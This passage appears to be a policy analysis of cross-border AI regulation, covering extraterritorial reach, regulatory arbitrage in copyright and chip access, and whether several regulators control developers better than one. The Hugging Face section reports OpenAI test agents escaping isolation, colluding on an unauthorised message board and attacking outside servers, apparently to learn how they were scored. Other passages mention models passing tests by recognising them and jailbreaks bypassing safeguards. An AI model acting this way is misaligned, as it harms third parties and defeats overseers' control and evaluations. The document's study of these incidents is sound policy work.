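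The argument is also hard to reconcile with American practice. In *Hartford Fire*, the Supreme Court applied American competition law to reinsurers in London. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), it held that a French blocking law did not prevent American courts from ordering a French aircraft maker to produce documents held in France. The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models covered foreigners everywhere. US sanctions on the five Chinese refiners reach further, because they punish Chinese companies for allegedly dealing in Iranian oil, a trade that need not involve any American.

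The United States therefore can't consistently object to EU law just because it affects companies abroad. It could still object to a rule that decided what Americans may read when using a service entirely within the United States, but little in the AI Act does that.

The EU's reply also has limits. It justifies conditions on a model offered in Paris, but it is less convincing when the Act covers a foreign firm that doesn't know a client is forwarding its AI output to Madrid, or when the Commission demands files from a server in China. Those files at least concern the company's business in Europe, whereas the US has no comparable link to a refinery in Shandong that buys oil from Iran.

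## Regulatory arbitrage by AI developers

Developers can sometimes take advantage of differences between national rules through regulatory arbitrage. This means arranging an activity so that a weaker rule applies, while still getting the benefit that the stricter rule puts conditions on. For example, a developer might train a model in a country with loose copyright law and then sell it in a country where the same training would have been illegal. The developer would then earn money in the stricter country without having followed its copyright rules for training.

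Companies have other ways of dealing with a rule they dislike, and commentators often confuse them with arbitrage.

| Response | What happens to the strict rule | What happens to the benefit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the market | It no longer applies | The company gives it up | Apple keeping Siri AI off European iPhones |
| Lobby | It changes for everyone | The company keeps it | Asking legislators for a copyright exception |
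| Defy the rule | It still applies | The company keeps it until someone enforces the rule | Clearview AI's unpaid fines |
| Arbitrage | It stays in force, but a weaker rule covers the activity | The company keeps it | Training abroad and selling at home |

Meta's licences for its Llama models are a middle case between leaving the European market and regulatory arbitrage, because they exclude European developers but let Europeans use other firms' products built on the models.

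### When moving pays

Arbitrage is possible only under three conditions:

- The strict rule depends on something the developer can move, such as the place of training or the company's registered seat.
- Another place has a weaker rule, and moving there costs less than complying.
- The developer can still sell in the strict country afterwards, or get whatever else it wanted there.

The AI Act's safety duties for models on the EU market don't meet the first condition, because they depend on where a company offers its model.

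Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would earn 100 from selling a model in a strict country. If it trained the model there, licences for the training data would cost 40. Training in a country that requires no licences would avoid that cost but add 10 for travel, data transfer and legal advice. The developer would keep 60 if it paid for the licences and 90 if it moved the training.

The strict country may later find a way, with probability *q*, to apply its rule to foreign training. If the developer then only has to buy the licences late, moving earns 90 − 40*q* on average, which exceeds 60 as long as *q* is below 75 percent. If the country instead shuts the model out of its market, the developer loses the whole 100, so moving earns 90 − 100*q* on average, which exceeds 60 only when *q* is below 30 percent. A government that can close its market therefore deters arbitrage far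 better than one that can only make the developer buy the licences late.

### Training abroad and the Getty case

A country's copyright law generally covers only copying that happens in that country, so a developer can copy millions of works where that is legal and then sell the finished model anywhere. Rättzén (2024), in *Location Is All You Need*, called this a loophole in the international copyright system. He thought developers could move training almost anywhere with little difficulty, since it needs only data, computers and people, but he knew of none that had yet done so to escape copyright law.

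*Getty Images v. Stability AI*, which the English High Court decided on 4 November 2025, shows how much the location of training can matter. Stability AI, a British company, developed the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, which licenses photographs, alleged that Stability had taken around 12 million of its images for training without consent, according to Shoosmiths' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty's central claim was that Stability had copied the images onto computers in the UK.

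Stability replied that all the computers it used for training were abroad, and asked the court to reject Getty's claim without a trial. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused in December 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), she did so because Stability had its principal place of business and many of its development staff in the UK, and some of those staff might have used the cloud computers from there. But by the trial in June 2025, Getty had to accept that it had no evidence of training in the UK, and it abandoned the claim.

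Location did not decide all of Getty's claims.

| Getty's claim | Result | Did the place of training decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stability copied images during training | Dropped | Yes |
| Stability took a substantial part of Getty's database | Dropped with the training claim | Yes, indirectly |
| Stable Diffusion's outputs reproduced Getty's images | Dropped after Stability blocked the prompts | No |
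| Stability imported an "infringing copy", the model itself | Dismissed, then appealed | No |
| Outputs carried Getty's trade marks | Succeeded for a limited number of images | No |

Getty's importing claim could have closed the loophole. British law restricts importing an infringing copy no matter where it was made, so a win for Getty would have kept the model out of the UK even if all the training had happened abroad. The judge agreed that software can count as an imported article, but she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its weights do not store, and have never stored, Getty's images.

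In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on that point in December 2025, calling it novel and important. The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The judge dismissed the training claim, and the appeal can't revive it. Her order states that Getty abandoned the claim after pursuing it through to closing submissions, so that nobody could later say the court had ruled on it.

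Even if Getty wins its appeal, developers might still be able to avoid liability in the UK. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights enter the UK only when someone downloads the model. The web version runs on servers abroad, so Stability could presumably keep offering it to British users.

Getty Images v Stability AI is limited evidence of arbitrage, because it shows that training a model abroad can defeat a copyright claim but not that Stability trained abroad for that reason. Developers also choose data centres for price and chip availability.

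American copyright law, which governs much of the world's AI training, is not clearly looser than European copyright law. EU law allows the copying of lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. The United States has no such rule and relies on "fair use", which courts judge case by case. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) contrasts two 2025 rulings. One held that Anthropic's training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies was not. The other rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research tool on material from Thomson Reuters.

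MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the Ross ruling in September 2026. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that Ross was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in such cases soon. A developer that moves training from London to Virginia therefore trades one uncertain rule for another. Japan's data-mining law is a better example of a looser rule.

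### Recital 106 and a German alternative

The AI Act tries to close the loophole by attaching copyright duties to placing a model on the EU market. The Act's Recital 106 applies the duty to have a copyright policy "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) describes the aim as preventing regulatory arbitrage, in which a provider gains an advantage in the EU by working under lower copyright standards elsewhere.

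Lawyers doubt that the recital can do this. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that recitals aren't binding and that Article 53, which contains the duty, doesn't mention training abroad. Quintais adds a deeper objection, using an example from the law professor Alexander Peukert. In it, a company trains a model entirely in Japan, ignores European opt-outs as Japanese law allows, and then offers the model in the EU. If a European author sues, it's uncertain whether a European court could hear the case. If it did, it would apply Japanese law to the training and probably find no infringement.

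Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, but that law does not govern copying in Japan. A company that copies works there could therefore argue that its policy is adequate even if it ignores every European opt-out. Meta and Google, which would benefit from this argument, supported the project behind Quintais's paper, though he states that he worked independently. Their funding is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it, since the argument rests on ordinary principles of copyright law.

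The best answer to Quintais is that the AI Act is not a copyright law. As he acknowledges, it treats models much like other regulated products, and the Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act without proving that it infringed anyone's copyright. The EU can set conditions for products on its market, including how companies make them. On this view, Recital 106 merely explains what an adequate policy must cover. But authors can't sue under the Act, only complain to the AI Office. The recital could therefore give the Commission power over foreign training without compensating the European author in the Japanese example.

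On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, against the American music generator Suno. Suno admitted that its training data included the disputed songs, among them "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls the ruling the first in Europe to hold that training entirely outside the EU can create copyright liability in Germany.

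The court applied American law, not German law, to the training in the United States. It decided that fair use did not cover Suno's copying and ordered the company to stop copying the songs for training there. It also found that versions of the model on German servers contained the songs, because short, simple prompts could largely reconstruct them. The English judge had reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion's weights, though on different evidence and under a different law.

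The Munich ruling may not help many other authors. The court's power to hear claims about foreign training came from a special law for collecting societies, and the court read that law as excluding publishers and record labels. Suno may also appeal. Applying the law of the place of training also doesn't stop developers from training in a country that permits it. If Suno had trained in Japan, the Munich court would have applied Japanese law under the same method. The finding about copies in the weights would be harder to avoid by moving training abroad, because it doesn't depend on where the training happened.

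Rättzén worries about the opposite problem, that a developer may face several conflicting laws for a single training run if many countries apply their copyright rules to foreign training. Brazil has indicated that it may follow the EU in doing so. He suggests borrowing from patent law, where treaties settled how far a country may act against imports made by a process it protects. Countries could similarly agree on when to restrict a model because of how its developer trained it.

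### Manus and the move to Singapore

Companies can also move their headquarters to another country. Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, was founded in China and moved to Singapore in July 2025 under American pressure, according to Caixin Global (2026). Meta later agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. Digitimes reports use the term "Singapore washing" in connection with Manus.

On 27 April 2026 China's main planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus in a one-line statement, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). It told the parties to unwind the deal. Chinese authorities had reportedly also stopped two of the founders from leaving the country, according to NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026). Meta said the deal complied fully with the law, but *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports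 that the two companies unwound it.

The move to Singapore fits the definition of arbitrage if its purpose was to make Manus seem less Chinese to Americans while keeping technology and staff it had built up in China. The move might also have taken the sale to Meta outside Chinese review, but it failed to do so because Beijing did not treat where the company was based as decisive. Jason Jia, a consultant at the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, told Caixin that some of Manus's technology, such as its methods for learning users' preferences, came under China's export restrictions. He thought the move to Singapore and the transfer of data abroad could themselves trigger those restrictions.

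A company can change its address in a few months, but the move doesn't alter where its engineers did the original work. The Chinese government can also still put pressure on founders who have family or property in China. The US government and American developers can disregard the new address and treat the company as Chinese. Anthropic's ban on companies with majority Chinese ownership, for example, already covers their subsidiaries in Singapore.

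Manus is an imperfect guide to frontier developers because it sells an agent and does not train frontier models. Moving Alibaba or DeepSeek to Singapore would involve far more people and equipment, and Beijing would have a stronger reason to object.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers' use of chips rented abroad is the clearest case of arbitrage. American export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. But for years a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet, because the US government did not treat remote access as an export.

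The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training models in South-East Asian data centres to access Nvidia's chips.

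All three conditions held. The rule depended on where the chips were, the developers could move their data to the chips, and they could bring the trained weights home. The motive is also clearer than in Stability's case, because few companies would fly training data to Malaysia in suitcases if they could buy the same chips at home.

The American rule on remote access to chips, in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of this gap because it applies according to who uses the chips. It covers only large amounts of computing power, so smaller rentals remain possible. A Chinese developer could also use a shell company to hide its identity, but that would break the rule and so would not count as arbitrage.

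### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer can also avoid a rule by not releasing a model. Quintais notes that the AI Act largely exempts models that a company uses only internally or for research before release, though lawyers dispute how far that exemption goes. The developer gives up the income from selling the model, but it can keep much of the model's value by using it to write code or train the products it sells, including in Europe.

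Keeping a model internal is arbitrage only if the developer does it to avoid the rules, and developers usually have other good reasons. The model may be unfinished, too expensive to offer to the public or, like Anthropic's first Mythos model, too dangerous. A San Francisco developer would also gain less than it might expect, because California's law covers internal use.

### Race to the bottom or race to the top

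If arbitrage is easy, governments may compete to offer the weakest rules. Concern about such a "race to the bottom" is much older than AI. American lawyers have long debated whether Delaware attracted companies by offering their managers lenient corporate law. According to the law firm Freshfields, the copyright provisions of the AI Act were apparently meant to prevent a "race to the bottom".

David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued the opposite in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. He observed that trade often spreads strict standards, because producers who want to sell in a large, rich market must meet its rules. He called this the "California effect", after the state whose strict limits on car exhaust were adopted by other American states. German carmakers that already met American standards then supported stricter ones in Europe, where some of their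 competitors would have to catch up. Vogel also thought that most consumer and environmental rules cost companies too little to make them move. Bradford developed the Brussels effect from his work.

Each argument depends on premises that may hold for one rule and fail for another.

| Argument | Premise | Does it hold for frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | The developer can cheaply move what the rule depends on | Often for training, less for the company's seat, not for customers |
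| | It keeps access to the strict market | Only until that market's government changes the rule |
| | The rule costs enough to outweigh other reasons for staying | Possibly for copyright, rarely for safety testing |
| | Governments weaken rules to attract or keep developers | Some consider it |
| Race to the top | The strict market is too valuable to leave | Yes for most American developers, less so for Chinese ones |
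| | The rule covers the product sold there | Yes for safety duties, disputed for copyright in training |
| | Companies that comply want their rivals to comply too | Sometimes |

Vogel's argument works best for rules about products. A government can measure a car's exhaust without inspecting the factory, and the AI Office can test a model for dangerous abilities wherever the developer trained it. Copying during training leaves less evidence in the product, as Getty found. Recital 106 is meant to turn a rule about the process into a rule about the product, but this works only if the Commission can find out what a developer did in a foreign data centre.

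Frontier developers are also harder to move than their training data. They need thousands of advanced chips, enough electricity to run them, and researchers, who could easily find work with competitors if they disliked a move. An American developer that wants to train in a more permissive country may need the US government's permission to send chips there. Because only a few companies work at the frontier, attracting one would be very valuable to any government, which strengthens the motive to weaken rules. But the small number also makes these companies easier to watch, and regulators would soon notice one leaving.

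The record since 2025 does not show a general decline in safety rules. California, New York, Illinois, South Korea and Vietnam have all adopted AI laws. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that California's rules might influence federal rules, and California's rules have at least influenced other states. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, but it attributed the delay to late technical standards rather than to companies leaving.

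The evidence for a race to the bottom is stronger in copyright. DLA Piper reports that the British government was considering a copyright exception for data mining when the Getty judgment appeared. The proposal drew more than 11,500 responses.

In a race to the bottom, governments could also decline to pass new laws, and laws that were never passed are much harder to count. The British government has resisted compulsory testing, partly because it fears losing access to foreign technology, though its fear is that developers will withhold their products rather than move their laboratories.

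### Relocation and the threat of it

The moves by Manus and by Chinese companies renting foreign chips were mainly responses to the rivalry between the United States and China. Neither shows a frontier developer leaving a country because of its safety rules. The clearest evidence that developers might move over copyright is still only a warning from OpenAI. Years before ChatGPT, it told the US Patent and Trademark Office that copyright barriers to training could "drive innovation to a foreign jurisdiction with relaxed copyright constraints", as Rättzén recounts.

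Threatening to leave a jurisdiction costs a developer much less than moving, and the threat can change a rule if the government believes it. In that case the developer has lobbied successfully and doesn't need arbitrage. Officials can judge such a threat by asking what the company would actually move and whether the rule would still apply afterwards. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which would have meant giving up its European customers. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later signed the Code of Practice.

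## Whether several regulators control a developer better than one

Few developers can escape every country's rules by moving, so several regulators may examine the same model for the same danger. They could catch dangers that a single regulator would miss. They could also obstruct one another, or each could do less because it expects the others to do the work.

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), at a time when reformers of American government wanted to merge overlapping agencies because they saw duplication as waste. He described a flight he had taken on which the rudder malfunctioned and the pilot landed safely by using other parts of the aircraft. Designers provide more than one way to do a vital job because any single part can fail, and Landau argued that governments should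 do the same with agencies. The chance that everything fails at once shrinks quickly as designers add backups, but only if one failure doesn't cause the others.

Regulators in different countries may meet that condition better than agencies of one government, because they have different reasons to fail. An American agency might be lenient with OpenAI because the US government wants to stay ahead of China, and a French agency might be lenient with Mistral because it is a French company, but neither reason applies to a South Korean regulator.

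### How much three regulators could catch

Suppose a new model has a hidden hazard of a kind that a diligent regulator would catch 60 percent of the time. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance that at least one regulator catches the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| One diligent regulator | 0.6 | 60% |
| Three independent regulators | 1 − 0.4³ | 93.6% |
| Three that depend on the developer's report | 0.7 × 0.936 | 65.5% |
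| Three that rely on one another | 1 − 0.75³ | 57.8% |

Landau's argument is strongest when the regulators' errors are independent. If each of the three regulators misses the hazard 40 percent of the time, all three miss it 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 percent of the time.

The case for several regulators is much weaker if they know only what the developer reports. If the report reveals the hazard 70 percent of the time, all three regulators miss it the other 30 percent, and adding more regulators who read the same report can't change that. A fourth regulator would raise the chance of catching the hazard only from 65.5 to 68.2 percent. A report that revealed the hazard 90 percent of the time would raise it to 84.2 percent with the original three.

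Regulators who expect others to find a hazard may assign fewer staff to look for it. If this cuts each regulator's detection rate from 60 percent to 25 percent, three of them together catch slightly fewer hazards than one diligent regulator would. If the rate falls only to 30 percent, half the diligent rate, the three together still catch 65.7 percent.

More regulators also block more safe releases by mistake. If three independent regulators each wrongly block 10 percent of safe releases, and any one of them can block a release, together they block 27.1 percent of safe releases (1 − 0.9³). Requiring two of the three to agree before blocking a release would reduce wrongful blocks to 2.8 percent, but the regulators would then stop only 64.8 percent of hazardous releases.

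National borders change both sides of this calculation. A host government can usually block a model only in its own market, so a user in Seoul loses the 10 percent of safe releases that Korea wrongly blocks, not 27.1 percent. But that user gains nothing when the French regulator finds a fault unless the developer also fixes it in Korea or the French regulator tells the Korean one. Otherwise, Korean users have the same 60 percent protection they would have with only their own regulator.

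### When several controllers act on one process

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains accidents as failures of control. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she describes controllers, human or machine, that keep a process within safe limits by acting on their picture of its current state. Regulators fit this description fairly well, since each has some picture of what a developer is doing and gives orders based on it.

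Leveson draws on the psychologist Jacques Leplat, who thought accidents were most likely in overlap areas, where two controllers influence the same thing, and in boundary areas, where they control neighbouring things. It is often unclear who is responsible at the point where those neighbouring things meet.

Overlapping authorities can give conflicting orders. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after a ground controller and an automatic collision-avoidance system gave contradictory instructions. One crew obeyed the controller and the other the automatic system. Leveson points out that the crash would have been prevented if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed the system. Under international rules, pilots must now follow the automatic system when the two disagree.

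AI developers have no such rule for choosing between governments, and they nearly needed one in June 2026, when the American export order barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the AI Office had already had the power to demand access to the models for an evaluation, and the US government had refused a licence, Anthropic could not have obeyed both. But the AI Office's powers began in August, after the US government had lifted the order.

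Gaps tend to appear at the boundary between two controllers' areas of responsibility. Leplat described a steel plant where a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. Leveson describes a launch vehicle carrying a Milstar military satellite that failed because of an error in its software data. Nobody had tested the data because each testing group assumed another had. Leveson also cites a 1994 accident in which American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The officer who tracked aircraft believed her responsibility ended at the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area north of it believed the officer was tracking aircraft there too.

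The law firm Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* says that Britain's Online Safety Act covers AI-generated images that users share on a social network, but not a chatbot that talks only to its own user, doesn't search several websites and can't produce pornography. Ofcom, the media regulator, could therefore act on a chatbot's dangerous advice if someone posted it on a social network, but perhaps not if the chatbot gave the same advice in private.

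According to one researcher Leveson cites, such problems get worse the further two departments are from their common manager, and national regulators have no common manager.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that backups protect only against random, independent failures. All three engines on a jet flying out of Miami lost oil pressure because mechanics had left the same seal off each one. Several regulators could likewise all miss the same danger if they ran the same test and the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. Dulac and colleagues also warn that backups make people overconfident. Before the Challenger space shuttle's last launch, managers were more willing to accept the risk of cold weather because the booster joints had a second sealing ring, which failed along with the first.

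These accidents are somewhat biased evidence about overlap, because crashes that a second controller prevented don't produce accident reports. Leveson cites one figure that accounts for exposure: in a study of the steel industry, 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where several teams were working together, although these were only a small share of all areas. But those areas may have been more dangerous for other reasons. Regulators also have weeks to contact one another, unlike the crews over Germany.

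### Grok's sexualised images

By May 2025, some users of Elon Musk's social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, and by late December such requests had become a trend. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. By the end of January 2026, authorities on three continents had acted.

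| Date in 2026 | Authority | What it did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India | Ordered X to review Grok and report within 72 hours | X blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to Indian officials |
| 5 January | UK (Ofcom) | Asked X to explain its safeguards by 9 January | X replied on time and that day limited Grok's image replies on X to paying subscribers |
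| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok | Access returned on 1 February after promises from X |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocked Grok | Access returned on 23 January after similar promises |
| 12 January | UK (Ofcom) | Opened a formal investigation | Still open in October; X had fixed a separate fault in its age checks |
| 14 January | California | Opened an investigation, with an order to stop two days later | X announced wider restrictions late on 14 January |
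| 16 January | Philippines | Blocked Grok | Access returned on 21 January after xAI promised changes for the local market |
| 26 January | EU | Opened a case under the Digital Services Act | No decision by 3 December |
| 11 June | Canada | Found that X and xAI had broken privacy law | xAI accepted some of the recommendations |

Grok was posting the images publicly, and users and journalists discovered the problem before any regulator acted. The case is therefore a poor test of Landau's argument, which concerns hazards that one inspector might overlook.

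The EU had a chance to find the danger earlier. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and report the risks of their own services. Vergnolle read X's three annual reports and found that none assessed Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission already had reason to worry about Grok, because it had asked X in September 2025 about antisemitic posts the chatbot had written, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. But a system built on companies' own reports works badly when a company leaves out its riskiest product, and more authorities reading the same reports would have been no better informed.

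The authorities' investigations did turn up different problems. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) concluded that Grok's image tool had launched without proper safeguards or enough thought about harm to privacy. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that, under certain conditions, accounts that had not proved their age could still open pornography on X. That fault was not directly related to Grok, and X corrected it as soon as Ofcom raised it. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the Commission is examining whether X sent it the required risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform. Overlapping regulation has therefore produced a fuller account of what X did wrong, though long after the harm occurred.

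It is harder to say which authority made X change Grok. News reports of the January restrictions credit different authorities. The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) places the announcement after California's investigation and the countries' blocks. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* includes an account in which X acted under pressure from European regulators. The dates fit both versions, since X acted within hours of California's announcement, two days after Ofcom opened its case and four days after Indonesia's block.

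The terms of the restrictions are better evidence. X said it would stop everyone from using Grok's account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. It stopped users from *creating* images of people in bikinis or underwear only in places where that was illegal. Two days earlier, Britain had announced that it was bringing into force a law against making intimate images of people without their consent. The second restriction depended on what each country's law prohibited rather than on how many authorities were investigating. X limited it by location, as the earlier cost comparison would predict. California's investigation protected people in countries without such a law only through the restriction that X applied everywhere.

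A comparison with Japan suggests that the power to punish mattered too. The Japanese government summoned X's local subsidiary on 9 January and asked for improvements. A week later it had received no answer, although X had met Ofcom's deadline. Japan's AI law has no penalties, while Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block a site. One company's response to two requests can't prove much, but it makes sense that X answered the regulator with the stronger power to punish it.

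None of this fully stopped the images. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised pictures of people even when users said the subjects had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). In June, Grok's platform was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

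The governments also relied on promises when they lifted their blocks. An Indonesian official said that X had introduced "layered" measures which the ministry would keep checking, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). xAI had told the Philippines that it would adapt Grok to the local market and exclude pornography entirely, according to The News International's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*. Malaysia restored access on 23 January because X had confirmed new safeguards. Three days later a Commission official told reporters that X's fixes had not convinced the Commission. Leveson would describe these regulators as controllers with different pictures of the same process. The Malaysian and European authorities may have been judging different versions of Grok, but a shared test would have shown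 whether they were.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. Two of its models had broken out of a test and got into Hugging Face's servers. This hazard was much less visible than Grok's images because most of the evidence was in OpenAI's own records.

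| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What happened | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Disclosed the break-in | First public account from the company |
| August | METR | Published an independent investigation | Scale and likely motive of the attack |
| 7 September | European Commission | Confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report on a related episode | The contents are not public |
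| September | US senators | Sent OpenAI questions about the break-in | No public findings known |
| 29 September | A public interest law group | Sued OpenAI | A claim that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct |
| October | AI Office | Its formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public | Replies under assessment in December |
| October | US Federal Trade Commission | Confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies | No public findings known |
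| 16 November | California | Sued OpenAI | An allegation of more than 80 losses of control |

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has no legal power over developers. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to do so mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

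According to the complaint described in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), California's investigation produced a different fact, OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses OpenAI of failing to stop the agents and of deceiving the public, which would break California's law on unfair and unlawful business practices. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out. No court has ruled on the allegations.

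People outside government found another incident. Cornelißen reports that on 11 September researchers published an account of an attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a library of software packages. The attack happened in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. If anyone had told regulators at the time, they might have started asking about OpenAI's testing before July.

The case supports the argument for overlap, because METR, California and the researchers each revealed something the others had not published. But only California was a regulator, and METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation for much of what it saw.

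Both authorities also had trouble getting information from OpenAI. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew of. Brussels had separately decided that the documents OpenAI gave it voluntarily were inadequate. Leveson states the general principle that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and both regulators' channel depends on what OpenAI discloses.

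Overlap may still help regulators, because a developer has to answer each one separately. In the earlier example, three regulators reading one report caught 65.5 percent of hazards. Suppose each asks its own questions, and each set of answers independently has a 70 percent chance of revealing the hazard. Each regulator then catches 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent of hazards, and the three together catch 1 − 0.58³ = 80.5 percent. The answers won't be fully independent, since the same lawyers may write them all, so the share caught would lie between 65.5 and 80.5 percent.

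Regulators can also check a developer's separate answers against each other. The Commission asked OpenAI how many safety incidents it had recorded, and California says it received a figure of more than 80. If OpenAI gave the Commission a much lower number, either the two authorities used different definitions or one of the answers was incomplete. They would discover the discrepancy only by comparing the answers.

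One regulator's knowledge may do little to help another. The European Commission, for example, received an incident report about a wiki in Graz, Austria, that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. OpenAI publicly confirmed the episode on 5 September, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had the report, but a spokesman refused to say when it had arrived. The AI Act requires prompt reports, but according to a press account that Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks. An official in Sacramento reading the news on 7 September could not have learned from it how long the Commission had known.

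OpenAI changed how it trains models, but no authority is known to have ordered the changes. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after another research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without a live internet connection.

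OpenAI attributed the second pause to the new incident. The Commission's threat could also have played a part, since it had spoken publicly of recalling models nine days earlier. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, which began in the summer according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), could have influenced the decision too. California sued after both pauses, though OpenAI may well have expected a lawsuit. The best-supported explanation is that the incidents alarmed the company, and perhaps the prospect of liability did too. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that prospect came from having to answer to five authorities instead of one.

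### Joint testing

Governments could keep some of the benefits of overlap, with fewer of the drawbacks, by sharing the work. They have gone furthest in testing. In late 2024 the American and British AI institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before each was released. They published their results, reporting that known jailbreaks could usually get past Claude's built-in safeguards. The tests were voluntary, and neither institute could have stopped either release.

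A wider network of institutes, from nine countries and the EU, began work in November 2024. Its members have run joint exercises on how models behave in different languages and how to test AI agents. They ran these exercises mainly to compare methods, since two institutes can get different results from the same model if they word a question or set up the software differently. The exercises did not decide whether a model was fit for sale.

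Institutes also test models separately. Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was still waiting for access to Mythos in July but was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September.

A joint test saves money and spares the developer from answering the same questions many times, but it gives regulators one chance to find a hazard instead of several. With the invented numbers above, a joint team that caught 75 percent of hazards would do better than three regulators reading the same report, but much worse than three working independently. Governments could reduce this loss by sharing the expensive parts, such as secure computers and access to the model, while letting each institute write some of its own tests.

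### Shared incident reports

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) already keeps a public record of AI incidents, open to any regulator. Its entry on the Canadian case, OECD's *Canadian Watchdog Finds X's Grok AI Tool Violated Privacy Laws* (2026), summarises the findings and explains why the OECD's monitor counts it as an incident. An AI system wrote the summary, which, according to the page, should not be treated as the OECD's official view. Regulators can use this record to count the kinds of harm that become public, but the AI Office can't use it to learn of an incident that a developer has reported only to California.

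Confidential reports would be more valuable for regulators to share. Developers already send them to California's Office of Emergency Services under state law and to the EU's AI Office under the AI Act. The Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator if the two have an agreement that protects it adequately. No such agreement with California about frontier models is publicly known. Without one, the two offices can hold reports on the same event without knowing what the other has.

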